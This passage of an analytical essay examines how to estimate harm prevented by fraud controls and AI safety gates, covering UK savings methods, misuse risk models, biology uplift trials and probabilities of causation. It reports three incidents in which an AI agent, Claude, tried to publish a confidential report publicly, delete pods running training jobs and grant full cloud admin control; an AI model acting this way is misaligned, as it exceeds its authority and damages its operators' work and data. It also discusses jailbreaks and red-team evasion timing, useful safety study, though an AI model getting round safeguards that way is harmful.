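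Random sampling rightly ranks first because it can find fraud that nobody had noticed, whereas the amount of fraud detected depends on how hard anyone looked. But it is uncommon. The Public Sector Fraud Authority's *Cross-Government Fraud Landscape Report 2022/23 and 2023/24* (2026) found that only 20% of the 15 organisations it reviewed actively measured fraud. In the green homes example, the baseline comes from a risk assessment and detection data, and is 10% of spending, or $20 million in the first year.

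The **counterfactual** is the loss that would occur without the new control. The example assumes the 10% rate would continue, so losses would grow with spending to $27.2 million in the fifth year. Officials can also estimate the counterfactual by asking experts, fitting a statistical model or using difference-in-differences. The framework mentions control groups, but its table of the most relevant methods doesn't include experiments like Stripe's random release of flagged charges.

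Next comes the **effect of the intervention**. The paper forms cause 80% of the fraud and error, and officials expect the digital process to stop 90% of that, so losses should fall by 72%. The calculation is

savings = spending × baseline rate × share of losses targeted × effectiveness, summed over the savings period.

Spending is on record and a good sample can measure the baseline. The effectiveness is a forecast until somebody checks it.

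When several controls target the same losses, officials must avoid counting the savings twice. Suppose one control prevents 20% of fraud and another would recover 20% by itself. Together, the second recovers only 16% of the original losses, because it applies to the remaining 80%. The same double counting can occur when an AI gate sits in front of a model that also refuses some requests itself.

The **savings period** is the length of time over which savings are credited to the control. In the example, the digital process starts halfway through the second year and the scheme ends after the fifth, so the period is three and a half years and the savings total $62.3 million. (One line of the example gives the total as $54.53 million, but the yearly amounts add up to $62.3 million.) If a program has no natural end, the default maximum is two years, because predictions about people's behaviour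 get less reliable over time. A two-year limit would reduce the savings in the example to $33.6 million, even though the control would work exactly as before.

Independent experts should then approve the method, and officials should review the result once the control has taken full effect. The review can raise or lower the claimed savings and support a separate estimate of the control's value after the savings period.

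An official total can stop including a control's savings even though the control still works. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions credited an identity check with saving £140 million a year until 2022/23, when the check became part of normal business. The department no longer attributes the check's savings to counter-fraud work, because it now compares against a system that already includes the check.

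### A grant scheme that fell from 55% to 2%

The UK Government illustrates measurement after the fact with a real grant scheme that reported minimal fraud and error in its first year. In the second year, officials began verifying applicants' identities, welfare status and property ownership, checking installations, looking for duplicate claims and enforcing price limits. From what these controls detected, officials concluded that the level of fraud and error had been 55% before the controls. After a year, it was 2%, and the reported savings were £422 million.

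The first year shows why a baseline shouldn't rest on reported fraud. An analyst who relied on the original reports would have set the baseline near zero and concluded that there was almost no fraud for the new controls to prevent.

But the replacement baseline came from the controls under evaluation, so any errors in those controls could also inflate the savings. Suppose 10 of the 55 percentage points were eligible households refused because they couldn't produce the right documents. If the £422 million represents a fall of 53 points in a fixed budget, each point is worth about £8 million, and the savings would wrongly include about £80 million that those households were entitled to.

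Fraud that the controls can't recognize would be missing from the 55%. If the same checks also produced the 2%, applicants who had learned to forge the required documents would be counted as honest. The mix of applicants may also have changed between the two years, as in any before-and-after comparison.

Even with these problems, it seems unlikely that the controls did nothing. A fall of 53 points is too large to dismiss as ordinary variation, and whether an installation exists is a fairly plain fact. The evidence for a large reduction is much better than the evidence for the £422 million figure, which also combines prevention with detection. Officials could test the baseline by investigating a random sample of first-year grants, using evidence that the new controls didn't rely on. The framework itself ranks this method highest.

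### Why modelled savings need a panel's approval

Since 2022/23, British departments have had to submit all estimated or modelled savings to a Prevention Panel, a group of independent experts that meets quarterly. The panel checks whether each method is reasonable and consistent with other departments' methods, and other public bodies can reuse the methods it approves.

Outside review is useful partly because departments can benefit from a high number. In 2023/24, at the government's request, they began setting themselves financial targets that count both prevented and recovered money. The Public Sector Fraud Authority reports that, after it excluded one-off events, departments achieved £341.3 million against a combined target of £331.4 million. Counting savings over a slightly longer period could easily produce that 3% margin. The framework warns that financial targets can draw effort towards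 easy wins, and that people may manipulate reported savings to obtain funding.

Reported prevention fell from £334 million in 2021/22 to £201 million in 2022/23, mainly because the reporting guidance had changed. Besides requiring the panel's approval, the authority stopped departments from counting errors that routine controls had prevented. It said a comparison over time would be misleading, so its five-year trend chart showed only detected and recovered amounts.

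Prevention then more than doubled, to £413 million in 2023/24. These figures leave out tax and welfare fraud by the public, which other departments report separately. Splitting the totals shows where the growth came from:

| Type of prevention | 2022/23 | 2023/24 |
|---|---|---|
| Payments stopped when officials detected fraud or error | £160m | £159m |
| Estimated or modelled savings | £41m | £254m |
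| Total | £201m | £413m |

The value of stopped payments barely changed, so modelled savings account for all the growth. Of the £254 million increase, £201 million was future loss, the money officials calculated would have kept going out if nobody had detected the problem. The other £53 million came from one National Health Service control on free prescriptions. That control was already in place, but its savings were first measured in 2023/24, so this part of the increase doesn't show that prevention improved.

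The authority considers the £159 million certain because it can point to the payments that officials stopped. Those amounts may be certain, but the loss prevented is less certain because someone who fails with one falsified application can submit another. The panel can't observe the prevented loss either. It can reject implausible assumptions, but any method it approves still depends on assumptions about what would have happened.

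### Three assumptions and one total

In an invented example, a benefits agency's gate stops 1,000 monthly payments of £1,000 each, all to different people. The agency estimates

money saved = £1 million × share that were fraudulent × (1 − share resubmitted successfully) × months the fraud would have lasted.

For simplicity, a successful resubmission wipes out the whole saving, and the government recovers nothing later. With 70% fraudulent, 20% resubmitted successfully and a 12-month savings period, the total is £6.72 million. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

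| Assumption | Low and high values | Money saved |
|---|---|---|
| Share that were fraudulent | 50% and 90% | £4.80m and £8.64m |
| Share resubmitted successfully | 30% and 10% | £5.88m and £7.56m |
| Savings period | 6 and 24 months | £3.36m and £13.44m |

The estimated saving from the same 1,000 stopped payments ranges from £2.1 million if all three assumptions are unfavourable to £19.4 million, over nine times as much, if all three are favourable. The calculation also leaves out the cost to legitimate claimants, who make up 30% of the people stopped in the middle case.

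The agency can investigate a random sample of stopped payments to estimate the share that were fraudulent. It can also look for resubmissions by tracing names, addresses and bank accounts, but it will miss fraudsters who change all three.

The savings period is harder to check. The Department for Work and Pensions uses average durations for each benefit, based on hundreds of thousands of real overpayments. This is much better than picking a round number, but the records cover only detected overpayments. Undetected frauds may last longer, which would make the average too low. The average might also be too high for the frauds that a new gate stops, if those are the obvious ones that another check would have caught within a month.

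The agency must also avoid counting the same months of savings twice. If it claims two years of savings for stopping a fraudster in January, and the gate stops the same person again in April, most of the two years starting in April are already in the total.

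## Risk models for harms too rare or grave to test

A benefits agency can investigate a sample of the payments it stopped. A developer that blocks requests for help with a biological weapon can't release even one of them to see what follows, so it has to estimate the prevented harm from a model. The usual model is a product:

prevented harm = attempts × (chance of success with unguarded AI − chance of success with guarded AI) × harm per success.

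"Guarded" means that the gate is on, and "unguarded" means the same AI without it.

In an invented example, 1,000 people a year try to carry out a certain kind of attack:

| Help available | Chance of success | Successes a year |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.1% | 1 |
| Unguarded AI | 0.5% | 5 |
| Guarded AI | 0.15% | 1.5 |

The gate prevents 3.5 successful attacks a year. If each would have injured 100 people, it prevents 350 injuries.

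The formula doesn't use the row for no AI, but that row shows that even with the gate on, the AI adds half an attack a year to what would have happened if nobody had built it. The estimate of prevented attacks would also be higher if the AI were more dangerous without the gate. If the success rate without the gate were 1% and the rate with it stayed at 0.15%, the gate would prevent 8.5 attacks a year, but the public would be no safer than before.

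The result is also proportional to the number of attempts, which is very hard to know. The gate prevents 0.35 attacks a year, or about one every three years, if there are 100 attempts a year, and 35 a year if there are 10,000.

### Turning delay into risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could estimate the guarded figure. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. The one in this paper concerns a hypothetical AI assistant that might help novices cause large-scale harm. The paper defines a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and it counts an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

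The model assumes that AI affects risk only through time. A "time-cost curve" gives the chance of success for someone who works on an attack for a given time, and a helpful AI raises that curve. A separate distribution, which the paper calls "willingness to pay", describes how long people keep trying before they give up. The yearly risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts, D is the damage per success, p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) describes how many people stop at time t. The integral is just the average chance of success across people with different amounts of patience.

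Safeguards slow the novice down. Suppose a novice makes Q requests a day to the unguarded assistant, so that r requests take r/Q days. If getting those requests past the safeguards takes an extra E(r) days, then

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q).

The novice reaches the same chance of success, but later, and some novices will have given up by then.

For example, suppose a novice makes 10 requests a day, and getting 10 requests past the safeguards takes two extra days. Thirty days' worth of help then takes 90 days to get. Half of all novices give up after 30 days and the other half after 90:

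| When the novice gives up | No AI | Unguarded AI | Guarded AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 30 days | 0% | 0.3% | 0% |
| After 90 days | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Average | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.15% |

The less patient novices get only ten days' worth of help through the safeguards, and the model assumes that nobody succeeds with less than two weeks' work. The averages match the rates in the multiplication above.

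A universal jailbreak is a trick that gets any request past the safeguards. If a novice could find one in five days, someone with 30 days to spend would have 25 days of full help, and the gate would prevent very little harm.

Clymer and colleagues subtract the risk without an assistant from the risk with a guarded one, because a safety case concerns how much risk the product adds. In their example, the difference is 0.5 attacks a year. (Their printed formula for the risk without an assistant uses the unguarded curve, which looks like a misprint.) The same curves also give the prevented harm, which is the unguarded risk minus the guarded risk, or 3.5 attacks a year.

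The unguarded assistant has no safeguards, while the guarded one has refusal training, identity checks, account bans and classifiers that screen requests and answers, so the 3.5 prevented attacks are the joint effect of all these safeguards. If the other safeguards alone would hold the success rate to 0.3%, the classifiers prevent 1.5 attacks. To find the classifiers' actual contribution, the developer would have to test the safeguards with and without them.

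### What the red team measures

Most of the inputs come from experts:

| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Attempts a year | Expert estimate |
| Damage per success | Expert estimate |
| How long people keep trying | Expert estimate |
| Chance of success without AI | Expert estimate |
| Chance of success with unguarded AI | Expert estimate, informed by tests of the AI's capabilities |
| Requests a novice makes per day | Expert estimate, informed by the same tests |
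| Time needed to evade the safeguards | Tests by a red team |

A red team is a group of people the developer pays to attack its own system. In the proposed test, experts write a set of harmful requests, and the red team tries to get useful answers to them. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded assistant's answer) and records how long the red team took.

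This step also relies on judgement. Constant bans would interrupt the testers, so the developer lets them keep their accounts and adds the time they would have lost to a ban, which it estimates in a separate test. Experts adjust that estimate for illegal ways around a ban, which testers can't try. The developer then extends the results into a smooth curve, and has to assume that the testers are at least as good at evading safeguards as real attackers.

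Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the model's assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative, which in a safety case means erring towards overestimating risk. The same choice can exaggerate the harm that a gate prevents. For example, a cautious developer might assume 10,000 attempts a year instead of 1,000. The estimated risk added by the guarded assistant then rises from 0.5 attacks to 5, which makes the safety case harder to pass, but the estimated prevented harm also rises from 3.5 attacks to 35. A developer that reuses its safety-case inputs to claim credit for the gate should therefore replace the high estimates of attempts, damage and unguarded success with low ones.

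The model also holds the number of attempts constant whichever assistant is available, so it leaves out people who would try only because an unguarded AI made success look possible.

### Help from another provider

So far the example has assumed that people stopped by the gate get no equivalent help elsewhere. If half of them get equally good help from another provider, or from a model they download and run themselves, the gate prevents 1.75 attacks instead of 3.5, and if all of them do, it prevents none.

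Some evidence suggests that this share could be substantial. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people with little biology experience access to models from several companies and asked them to solve problems relevant to biosecurity. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be used for both research and weapons. This is a reason to check before setting displacement to zero, but the figure doesn't measure how many blocked attackers would find help today, because the study used test problems and models from 2025.

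A developer could estimate displacement by giving its red team the requests that its gate refuses and paying them to get answers elsewhere. The share of answers as good as the unguarded assistant's would be a rough estimate. It would need frequent updates, because a rival's new release could change it suddenly.

Displacement also means that providers can't add up their claims. Suppose two companies have equally capable AIs and equally strong gates. If either switched off its gate, attackers would move to that company and the success rate would return to 0.5%. Each company can therefore correctly claim that its gate prevents 3.5 attacks while the other's stays on, but the two gates together prevent 3.5 attacks, not 7.

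### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Researchers can test part of the risk model by having people use AI on harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. They usually call the result "uplift," a word with several meanings. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that studies instead name the AI system, the human outcome, the population and the counterfactual.

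Uplift trials usually compare AI with no AI, but the effect of a gate is the difference between unguarded and guarded AI. Measuring it would require a group of participants who use the guarded version.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. The researchers gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. Participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

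Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62). So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

AI may still have helped with parts of the work. A larger share of the AI group kept cells alive through the required stages (68.8% against 55.3%), though chance could explain the difference. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues fitted a model that pooled all five tasks, and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

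Given that interval, the gate could either prevent or cause harm in this population. Suppose the ratio applied to whole attacks, and a perfect gate returned all 1,000 novices to the 0.1% success rate they would have without AI. If AI multiplies success by 2.62, the gate prevents 1.62 attacks a year. At 1.42, the unrounded estimate, it prevents 0.42. At 0.74, the gate causes 0.26 attacks, because the AI was making novices less likely to succeed. This could happen if novices trusted bad advice. In the trial, the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

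The researchers put the probability that AI helps at about 86%, so the gate is probably not harmful. But even the top of the interval is well below the fivefold increase, from 0.1% to 0.5%, in the multiplication example. A developer would need other evidence to assume a fivefold increase for novices using mid-2025 models.

Such evidence may exist for later models. The newest model in the trial became available four days before the trial ended, and AI has improved a great deal since then. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst-case risk from frontier models, or of what people could do with better tools built around those models.

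The results may not apply to people with more skill either. A trained biologist can ask a precise question and notice a wrong answer, while a novice may do neither. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with some university-level biology may gain more from AI than novices do. Many participants also made limited use of the models, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image for analysis. An average over these participants could hide a large effect on the rare capable and determined person, who may account for most of the risk.

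### Trials on computers and on paper

AI helped much more on computer-based tasks. Zhang and colleagues compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This result is compatible with the laboratory trial's, even though its interval starts almost exactly where the trial's ends, because choosing the right answer on a screen is a different task from keeping cells alive.

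An attack would probably involve both kinds of work, and the estimate depends heavily on how an analyst combines their ratios. If the analyst uses the laboratory ratio alone, the perfect gate in the example prevents 0.42 attacks a year. If an attacker must succeed at each kind of work separately, and accuracy on test problems translates directly into success at the first, the ratios multiply to about 5.9 and the gate prevents 4.9 attacks a year. Neither trial can show which calculation is more accurate.

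A newer and larger study asked participants to plan entire attacks. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, tested an unreleased model for Amazon on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. Their 527 participants had at most limited training in the relevant science. Some planned with the model from the start, some had only internet search, and some made a plan without the model and revised it with the model's help the next day. Experts who didn't know which plans had involved AI then rated each one.

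The researchers called an improvement material if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the rating scale, both for new plans and for revised ones. Only the radiological plans met that standard. The lack of material uplift in biology fits the laboratory trial's results better than the computer-based trial's, though the studies used different models and measured different things.

Amazon then trained the model to address the problems the study had found, updated its content moderation system and repeated the test. The new version no longer exceeded the thresholds. This compares one product before and after the company added protections, which is close to the comparison required to support a claim about a gate. But falling below a threshold doesn't show how much uplift the protections removed, and because Amazon changed the model and the moderation together, the result can't show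 the separate effect of either.

Nobody carried out the plans. Experts rated how likely each plan was to work, so the study used another kind of expert estimate in place of the missing outcome. Gupta and colleagues describe these ratings as "projective rather than empirically grounded."

### Doctors' estimates of hidden outcomes

Medicine offers a good test of whether experts can estimate outcomes that nobody observed. After a cardiac arrest, many patients stay in a coma, and doctors and families often decide to withdraw life support because recovery seems unlikely. The patient then dies, and nobody learns whether they would have woken up, which makes this another case of selective labels.

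In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) studied 2,391 cardiac arrest patients from one hospital. For 1,431 of them, withdrawal of life support or another fatal complication made it impossible to observe whether they would otherwise have recovered. The recovery rate is 26% if all of these patients would have died anyway and 86% if all would have recovered, and these worst-case bounds are too wide to guide treatment.

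To narrow them, 38 specialists from several countries spent more than 1,000 hours reviewing the cases. Three or four looked at each patient's records and scans together, then separately estimated the chance of recovery if treatment had continued. In 686 cases (48%), they disagreed about whether that chance was at least 1%, a threshold that earlier research had found matters for decisions about treatment.

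To check the specialists, the researchers showed them 34 cases again at least a year later, and the answers were mostly the same. The researchers also mixed in 30 patients who had recovered, without telling the specialists. The typical estimate for these patients was above 50%, and no specialist put any of them at 25% or lower.

Both results are encouraging, but neither covers the cases in dispute. Someone can give the same wrong answer twice, and patients who recovered may have looked healthier all along than those whose treatment stopped. The specialists had also trained in hospitals where doctors withdraw life support from patients who look unlikely to recover, and the deaths that follow seem to confirm the prediction.

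Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, used these estimates to train and compare prediction models. One model learned only from patients with known outcomes, and another also learned to match the specialists on the hidden cases. They ranked patients with known outcomes almost equally well, scoring 0.882 and 0.884 out of 1. On the hidden cases, the first model's predictions differed from the specialists' average estimate by a mean of 41 percentage points, and the second's by 5.

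A hospital that judged the models by how well they ranked known patients would see almost no difference. But the second model isn't necessarily better, because its probabilities for known patients were much less accurate, and the researchers stress that the specialists' estimates aren't ground truth for the hidden cases.

Experts on weapons have less to go on than these doctors, who have treated many patients and seen some recover. Before the laboratory trial's results were known, subject experts and people with strong forecasting records predicted that 12% of novices would finish the core tasks without AI and 27% would finish with it. The actual figures were 6.6% without AI and 5.2% with it. The forecasters clearly expected too many people to succeed with AI, but their predicted ratio of 2.25 between the two success rates could still be right, because it lies within the trial's wide interval.

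When experts disagree, averaging their estimates can hide how little they know. Suppose half of a panel estimates that 0.2% of attack attempts would succeed without the gate, and the other half estimates 1%. The average is 0.6%, which implies that a gate that holds success to 0.15% prevents 4.5 successful attacks per 1,000 attempts. The experts' own estimates imply either 0.5 or 8.5. Elmer and colleagues warn that an average can be meaningless when experts reason from different views of the problem, and suggest that the most optimistic and most pessimistic estimates might give a credible range.

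### Comparing safeguards

Despite these problems, a risk model can help a developer choose between safeguards. If attacks succeed 0.15% of the time with one gate and 0.25% with another, the first gate prevents more attacks whether there are 100 attempts a year or 10,000. The number of attempts and the damage per success multiply both results equally, so the developer can rank the gates without knowing those two quantities.

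The ranking can still depend on other guesses. Suppose an attacker needs 40 days to find a jailbreak for gate A, after which every request works, while gate B makes every request take three times as long. Someone who gives up after 45 days gets five days' worth of help past gate A and 15 past gate B. Someone who gives up after 90 days gets 50 past gate A and 30 past gate B. Gate A is better against impatient attackers and gate B against patient ones, so the choice depends on experts' estimates of how long attackers keep trying.

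A written model at least makes such disagreements visible. A critic who thinks a company has overstated its gate's value can point to the number of attempts, or to the missing allowance for displacement, and recalculate. Readers can also use the model to see where better evidence would help most. In the example, refining the guarded success rate from 0.15% to 0.14% would change the answer from 3.5 to 3.6, while varying the number of attempts across its plausible range would change it a hundredfold.

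Clymer and colleagues also use their model to plan for failures. In a simulation with example inputs, risk took three months to pass the acceptable level after a universal jailbreak appeared. If the inputs were right, a developer that could respond within one month would have had enough time. They call the model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" but think that an uncertain model is generally better than none.

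### Checking the model against history

Past attacks provide a partial check on a risk model. A thousand attempts a year, each with a 0.1% chance of success, would produce about ten successful attacks in a decade. If none are on record, at least one of those two estimates is probably too high.

This check can limit the estimate even if it doesn't show which number is wrong. In the example, unguarded AI multiplies successful attacks by 5 and guarded AI by 1.5, so the gate prevents 3.5 attacks for every one that would happen without AI. If no attack succeeded in ten years, the rule of three puts the rate without AI below about 0.3 a year, so the gate prevents at most about one attack a year. This limit assumes that the two multipliers are right, which can't be tested against history before AI, and that future attackers will be as numerous and capable as past ones.

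Outcomes after the gate's launch are even less informative. With 100 attempts a year, the model predicts an average of 0.5 successful attacks a year without the gate and 0.15 with it. If successful attacks happen independently, the chance of a year with none is about 61% without the gate and 86% with it. A developer that cites a year without successful attacks as proof that its gate works would therefore probably have had the same result without the gate.

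Ten years of data would separate the two possibilities much better, since the chance of seeing no attack in that time is under 1% without the gate and about 22% with it. But by then the developer will have replaced both the model and the gate many times, and attackers will have changed too.

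## Crediting the gate in a single case

A developer that knows roughly how many harms its gate prevents each year still can't tell which blocks prevented them. To credit the gate in a particular case, the developer needs the probability that harm would have followed without the block, given that the gate blocked the case and no harm followed.

The probability that the gate prevented harm in a single case is an instance of the probability of necessity, which *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2000) studies. This is the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without some event, given that both occurred. Here the event is the block and the outcome is the absence of harm.

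### What a randomized trial can say about one block

Suppose a provider blocks a random half of its flagged cases and releases the rest. Harm follows 30% of the released cases. It also follows 10% of the blocked ones, because some senders find help elsewhere and some blocks do damage themselves. Every flagged case belongs to one of four groups:

| Group | Harm if released | Harm if blocked |
|---|---|---|
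| The block prevents harm | Yes | No |
| Harm happens either way | Yes | Yes |
| The block causes harm | No | Yes |
| No harm either way | No | No |

Out of every 100 flagged cases, 30 lead to harm if released, and these make up the first and second groups. Another count gives 10 cases that lead to harm if blocked, and these make up the second and third groups. The second group therefore has between 0 and 10 cases, and the first has between 20 and 30. If the provider blocks all 100, no harm follows in 90 of them. The probability of necessity is the first group's share of those 90, which is between 20/90 and 30/90, or about 22% to 33%.

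In general, if h₀ is the harm rate among released cases and h₁ the rate among blocked ones,

max(0, h₀ − h₁) / (1 − h₁) ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(h₀, 1 − h₁) / (1 − h₁).

A larger trial would measure the 30% and the 10% more precisely, but the range would remain, because nobody can both block and release the same case. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) describes Tian and Pearl's bounds as tight, so narrowing them requires further assumptions or different data.

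If blocks never cause harm, the third group is empty and the answer is 22%. If the outcome after a block is independent of the outcome after a release, the first group has 100 × 30% × 90% = 27 cases and the answer is 30%. The trial can't show which assumption is right. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, face the same problem when they estimate how often a treatment makes individuals worse off. They assume a value for the correlation between the two potential outcomes and recommend trying a range of values, because the data can't determine the true one.

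Blocking cut the harm rate in this trial by two-thirds. If a released case did harm, the chance that blocking it would have prevented the harm is between 20/30 and 30/30, or 67% and 100%. The two-thirds reduction doesn't mean that a given block had a 67% chance of preventing harm.

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) uses a medical example to show why average results don't establish what an intervention did in a single case. Half of all patients with a certain disease die without treatment. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. A trial would show the same 80% survival rate for both treatments.

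Out of 100 patients, 80 survive under either treatment, but the first saves 30 and kills nobody, while the second saves 40 and kills 10 who would have lived without it. A survivor of the first therefore has a 30/80 = 37.5% chance of owing her life to it, and a survivor of the second has a 40/80 = 50% chance. Two gates could differ in the same way if one misses some attacks, while the other stops more attacks but also blocks urgent security repairs.

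### Using more information about the case

Details about the sender can narrow the range. Suppose half of the flagged requests come from unknown senders. These requests lead to harm 60% of the time if released and never if blocked. The other half come from verified administrators. These never lead to harm if released, but they do 20% of the time if blocked, because a security hole stays open. The overall rates of harm are still 30% if released and 10% if blocked, but the probability of necessity is now exactly 60% for a request from an unknown sender and 0 for one from an administrator. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) derives narrower bounds from this kind of information.

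Records of ordinary use can also help if the provider can combine them with a trial. Suppose the trial found a 30% harm rate on release, and human reviewers now decide which of 1,000 similar flagged cases to block. They release 500, of which 50 do harm. The trial implies that about 300 of the 1,000 would do harm if released, so the other 250 or so must be among the 500 that the reviewers blocked. If harm still occurred in 50 of the blocked cases, the reviewers prevented harm in 200 to 250 of the other 450. For one of those 450 blocks, the probability of necessity is between 44% and 56%.

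This is well above the 22% to 33% in the trial because the reviewers are good at picking out dangerous cases. Neither data source alone would show that. The calculation requires the trial and the later cases to come from the same mix of senders, which is less likely if attackers have changed their methods.

### If a block always stops the harm

When h₁ is 0, both ends of the range equal h₀, so the probability that a block prevented harm is the share of such cases that would have done harm if the gate had let them through. A gate that blocks every flagged case has no overlap, so this share can't be estimated from its log.

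Under the earlier assumptions about how harm changes with the score, there is a 2% to 7.5% chance that blocking the network script that scored 0.91 prevented a break-in.

A gate can prevent a lot of harm even if each individual block probably prevented none. In the year-long release experiment, the blocks prevented an estimated 494 break-ins, or about one for every 20 requests blocked. If the provider claimed that a randomly chosen block had stopped a break-in, the claim would be false about 19 times out of 20.

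Courts face a similar problem when someone sues over an illness that a chemical may have caused. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required the exposure to at least double the risk, which is enough to make it more likely than not that the chemical caused a given case (assuming the exposed and unexposed groups are comparable). For a gate whose blocks always work, the equivalent standard is that more than half of similar cases would do harm if released. Few gates would meet that standard near the cutoff, though some might at the highest scores.

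Evidence about the particular case can change the answer a lot. The 7.5% figure is far too low if police later find that the sender of the network script had passwords stolen from the same company, and far too high if she turns out to be the company's administrator.

### Three incidents at Anthropic

For the three incidents that it credits auto mode with preventing, Anthropic's August post establishes what Claude tried to do, but the harm that would have followed is less certain:

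| What Claude attempted | What else might have stopped it | What the damage depended on |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a report on a public code-sharing site | A network filter, or a missing login | What was in the report, and whether an outsider found it |
| Killing processes across about 2,000 pods and deleting running jobs | Limits on Claude's permissions, or an engineer who noticed | How much work the jobs had saved |
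| Granting full administrative control of a cloud account | A company policy on cloud roles, or a later review of access | Whether anyone misused the role |

In the first incident, Claude tried to upload the report to an internal drive and, when that failed, to the public site. Auto mode blocked the second upload and asked the user what to do next. Publishing a confidential report could be serious, but the post doesn't say how sensitive this one was. Someone might also have taken it down before any outsider read it.

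The mass deletion is the most convincing of the three cases, because the commands would have caused the damage almost directly. Claude had queued deletions of pods, which are small groups of programs that run together on a cluster of computers. According to Anthropic, these deletions would have shut down training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs, the chips used to train AI models.

The size of the loss is still unclear because it depends on how recently the training jobs had saved their progress. If 500 GPUs were running jobs that saved every hour, an interruption would waste about half an hour on each, or 250 GPU-hours. If the jobs hadn't saved anything for a week, it would waste 84,000 GPU-hours.

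The third incident is different because granting access does no damage by itself. Someone had asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full control of the account. If that role would have stayed in place for three months, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of serious misuse in that time, blocking 1,000 such grants would prevent one serious misuse on average. Removing that risk is worthwhile, but it is more accurate to say that auto mode prevented an excessive grant of access than that it prevented harm.

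Anthropic says that in every case Claude either found a safer approach or checked with the user. This is useful evidence about Y(1), because it suggests that Claude didn't do the same damage in another way, but it doesn't establish Y(0).

A company's permission rules could not have been a backup for the classifier here, because Claude Code applies them first and any command they forbade would never have reached the classifier. But a cloud provider's own permission system acts only when a command runs, so it had no chance to block these commands and remains a possible backup.

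Anthropic could look up whether Claude's account had permission to delete the jobs and when each job had last saved its progress. If the account lacked permission, the block prevented nothing, however dangerous such commands usually are. It would be harder to find out whether the user would have refused the command if Claude Code had asked her, since anyone who knows the outcome is likely to say they would have refused.

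### Backup safeguards

Philosophers call it preemption when one cause acts first and another would have produced the same result. Their standard example for prevention comes from Michael McDermott, who in 1995 imagined catching a ball flying towards a brick wall with a window behind it. Most people at first deny that the catch saved the window, because the wall would have stopped the ball. But the ball never reached the wall, so if anything saved the window, it seems to have been the catch.

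In *Preemptive Prevention* (2000), John Collins replaced the wall with a second person who would have caught the ball. People are more willing to credit the first catcher in this version, though the window was equally safe. Collins suggested that this is because we can easily imagine the second person dropping the ball, while a ball passing through a brick wall is far-fetched.

Backups to a gate vary in the same way. A cloud system that refuses every command from an account without permission is much like the wall, and a tired engineer watching a dashboard is more like the second catcher. If the backup would have failed 30% of the time, and the attempt would certainly have done harm with neither safeguard in place, the gate's block had a 30% chance of making a difference.

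Richens and colleagues define the harm or benefit of an action by comparing what happened with what would have happened under a chosen default. For the public upload, the default could be a system without auto mode but with every other safeguard in place. If a network filter would certainly have stopped the upload, auto mode brought no benefit by this definition.

They also offer a version that counts only an action's effects along chosen causal paths. An analyst could use it to exclude the filter's reaction by assuming that the filter, which did nothing in the real event, would also have done nothing without auto mode. Under that assumption, the upload would have gone through, so auto mode gets full credit for stopping it.

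The first comparison suits a company deciding whether it needs auto mode, because a filter would still react if auto mode were removed. The second is more useful for finding out which safeguard stopped the leak that day. I think the first is also better for public claims, since most people who read that a gate "prevented" a leak will assume the leak would have happened without it.

### Sharing credit between two gates

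Overlapping safeguards also make it difficult to divide the total harm prevented among them. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts, each of which would do one harm if nothing stopped it. Two gates check the attempts in turn, and each catches 80% independently of the other.

The first gate blocks 80 of 100 attempts. The second blocks 16 of the remaining 20, and 4 get through. Together the gates prevent 96 harms. If the company removed the first gate, the second would block 80 of the 100 and 20 would get through, 16 more than before. Removing the second gate instead would also let 16 more through.

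| Method | First gate | Second gate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks in the log | 80 | 16 | 96 |
| Extra harms if the company removed only that gate | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Equal shares | 48 | 48 | 96 |

If gates are credited by log, the credit each one gets depends entirely on their order. If the company swapped them, the second gate would be credited with the 80 blocks and the first with the 16, although neither gate had got better or worse.

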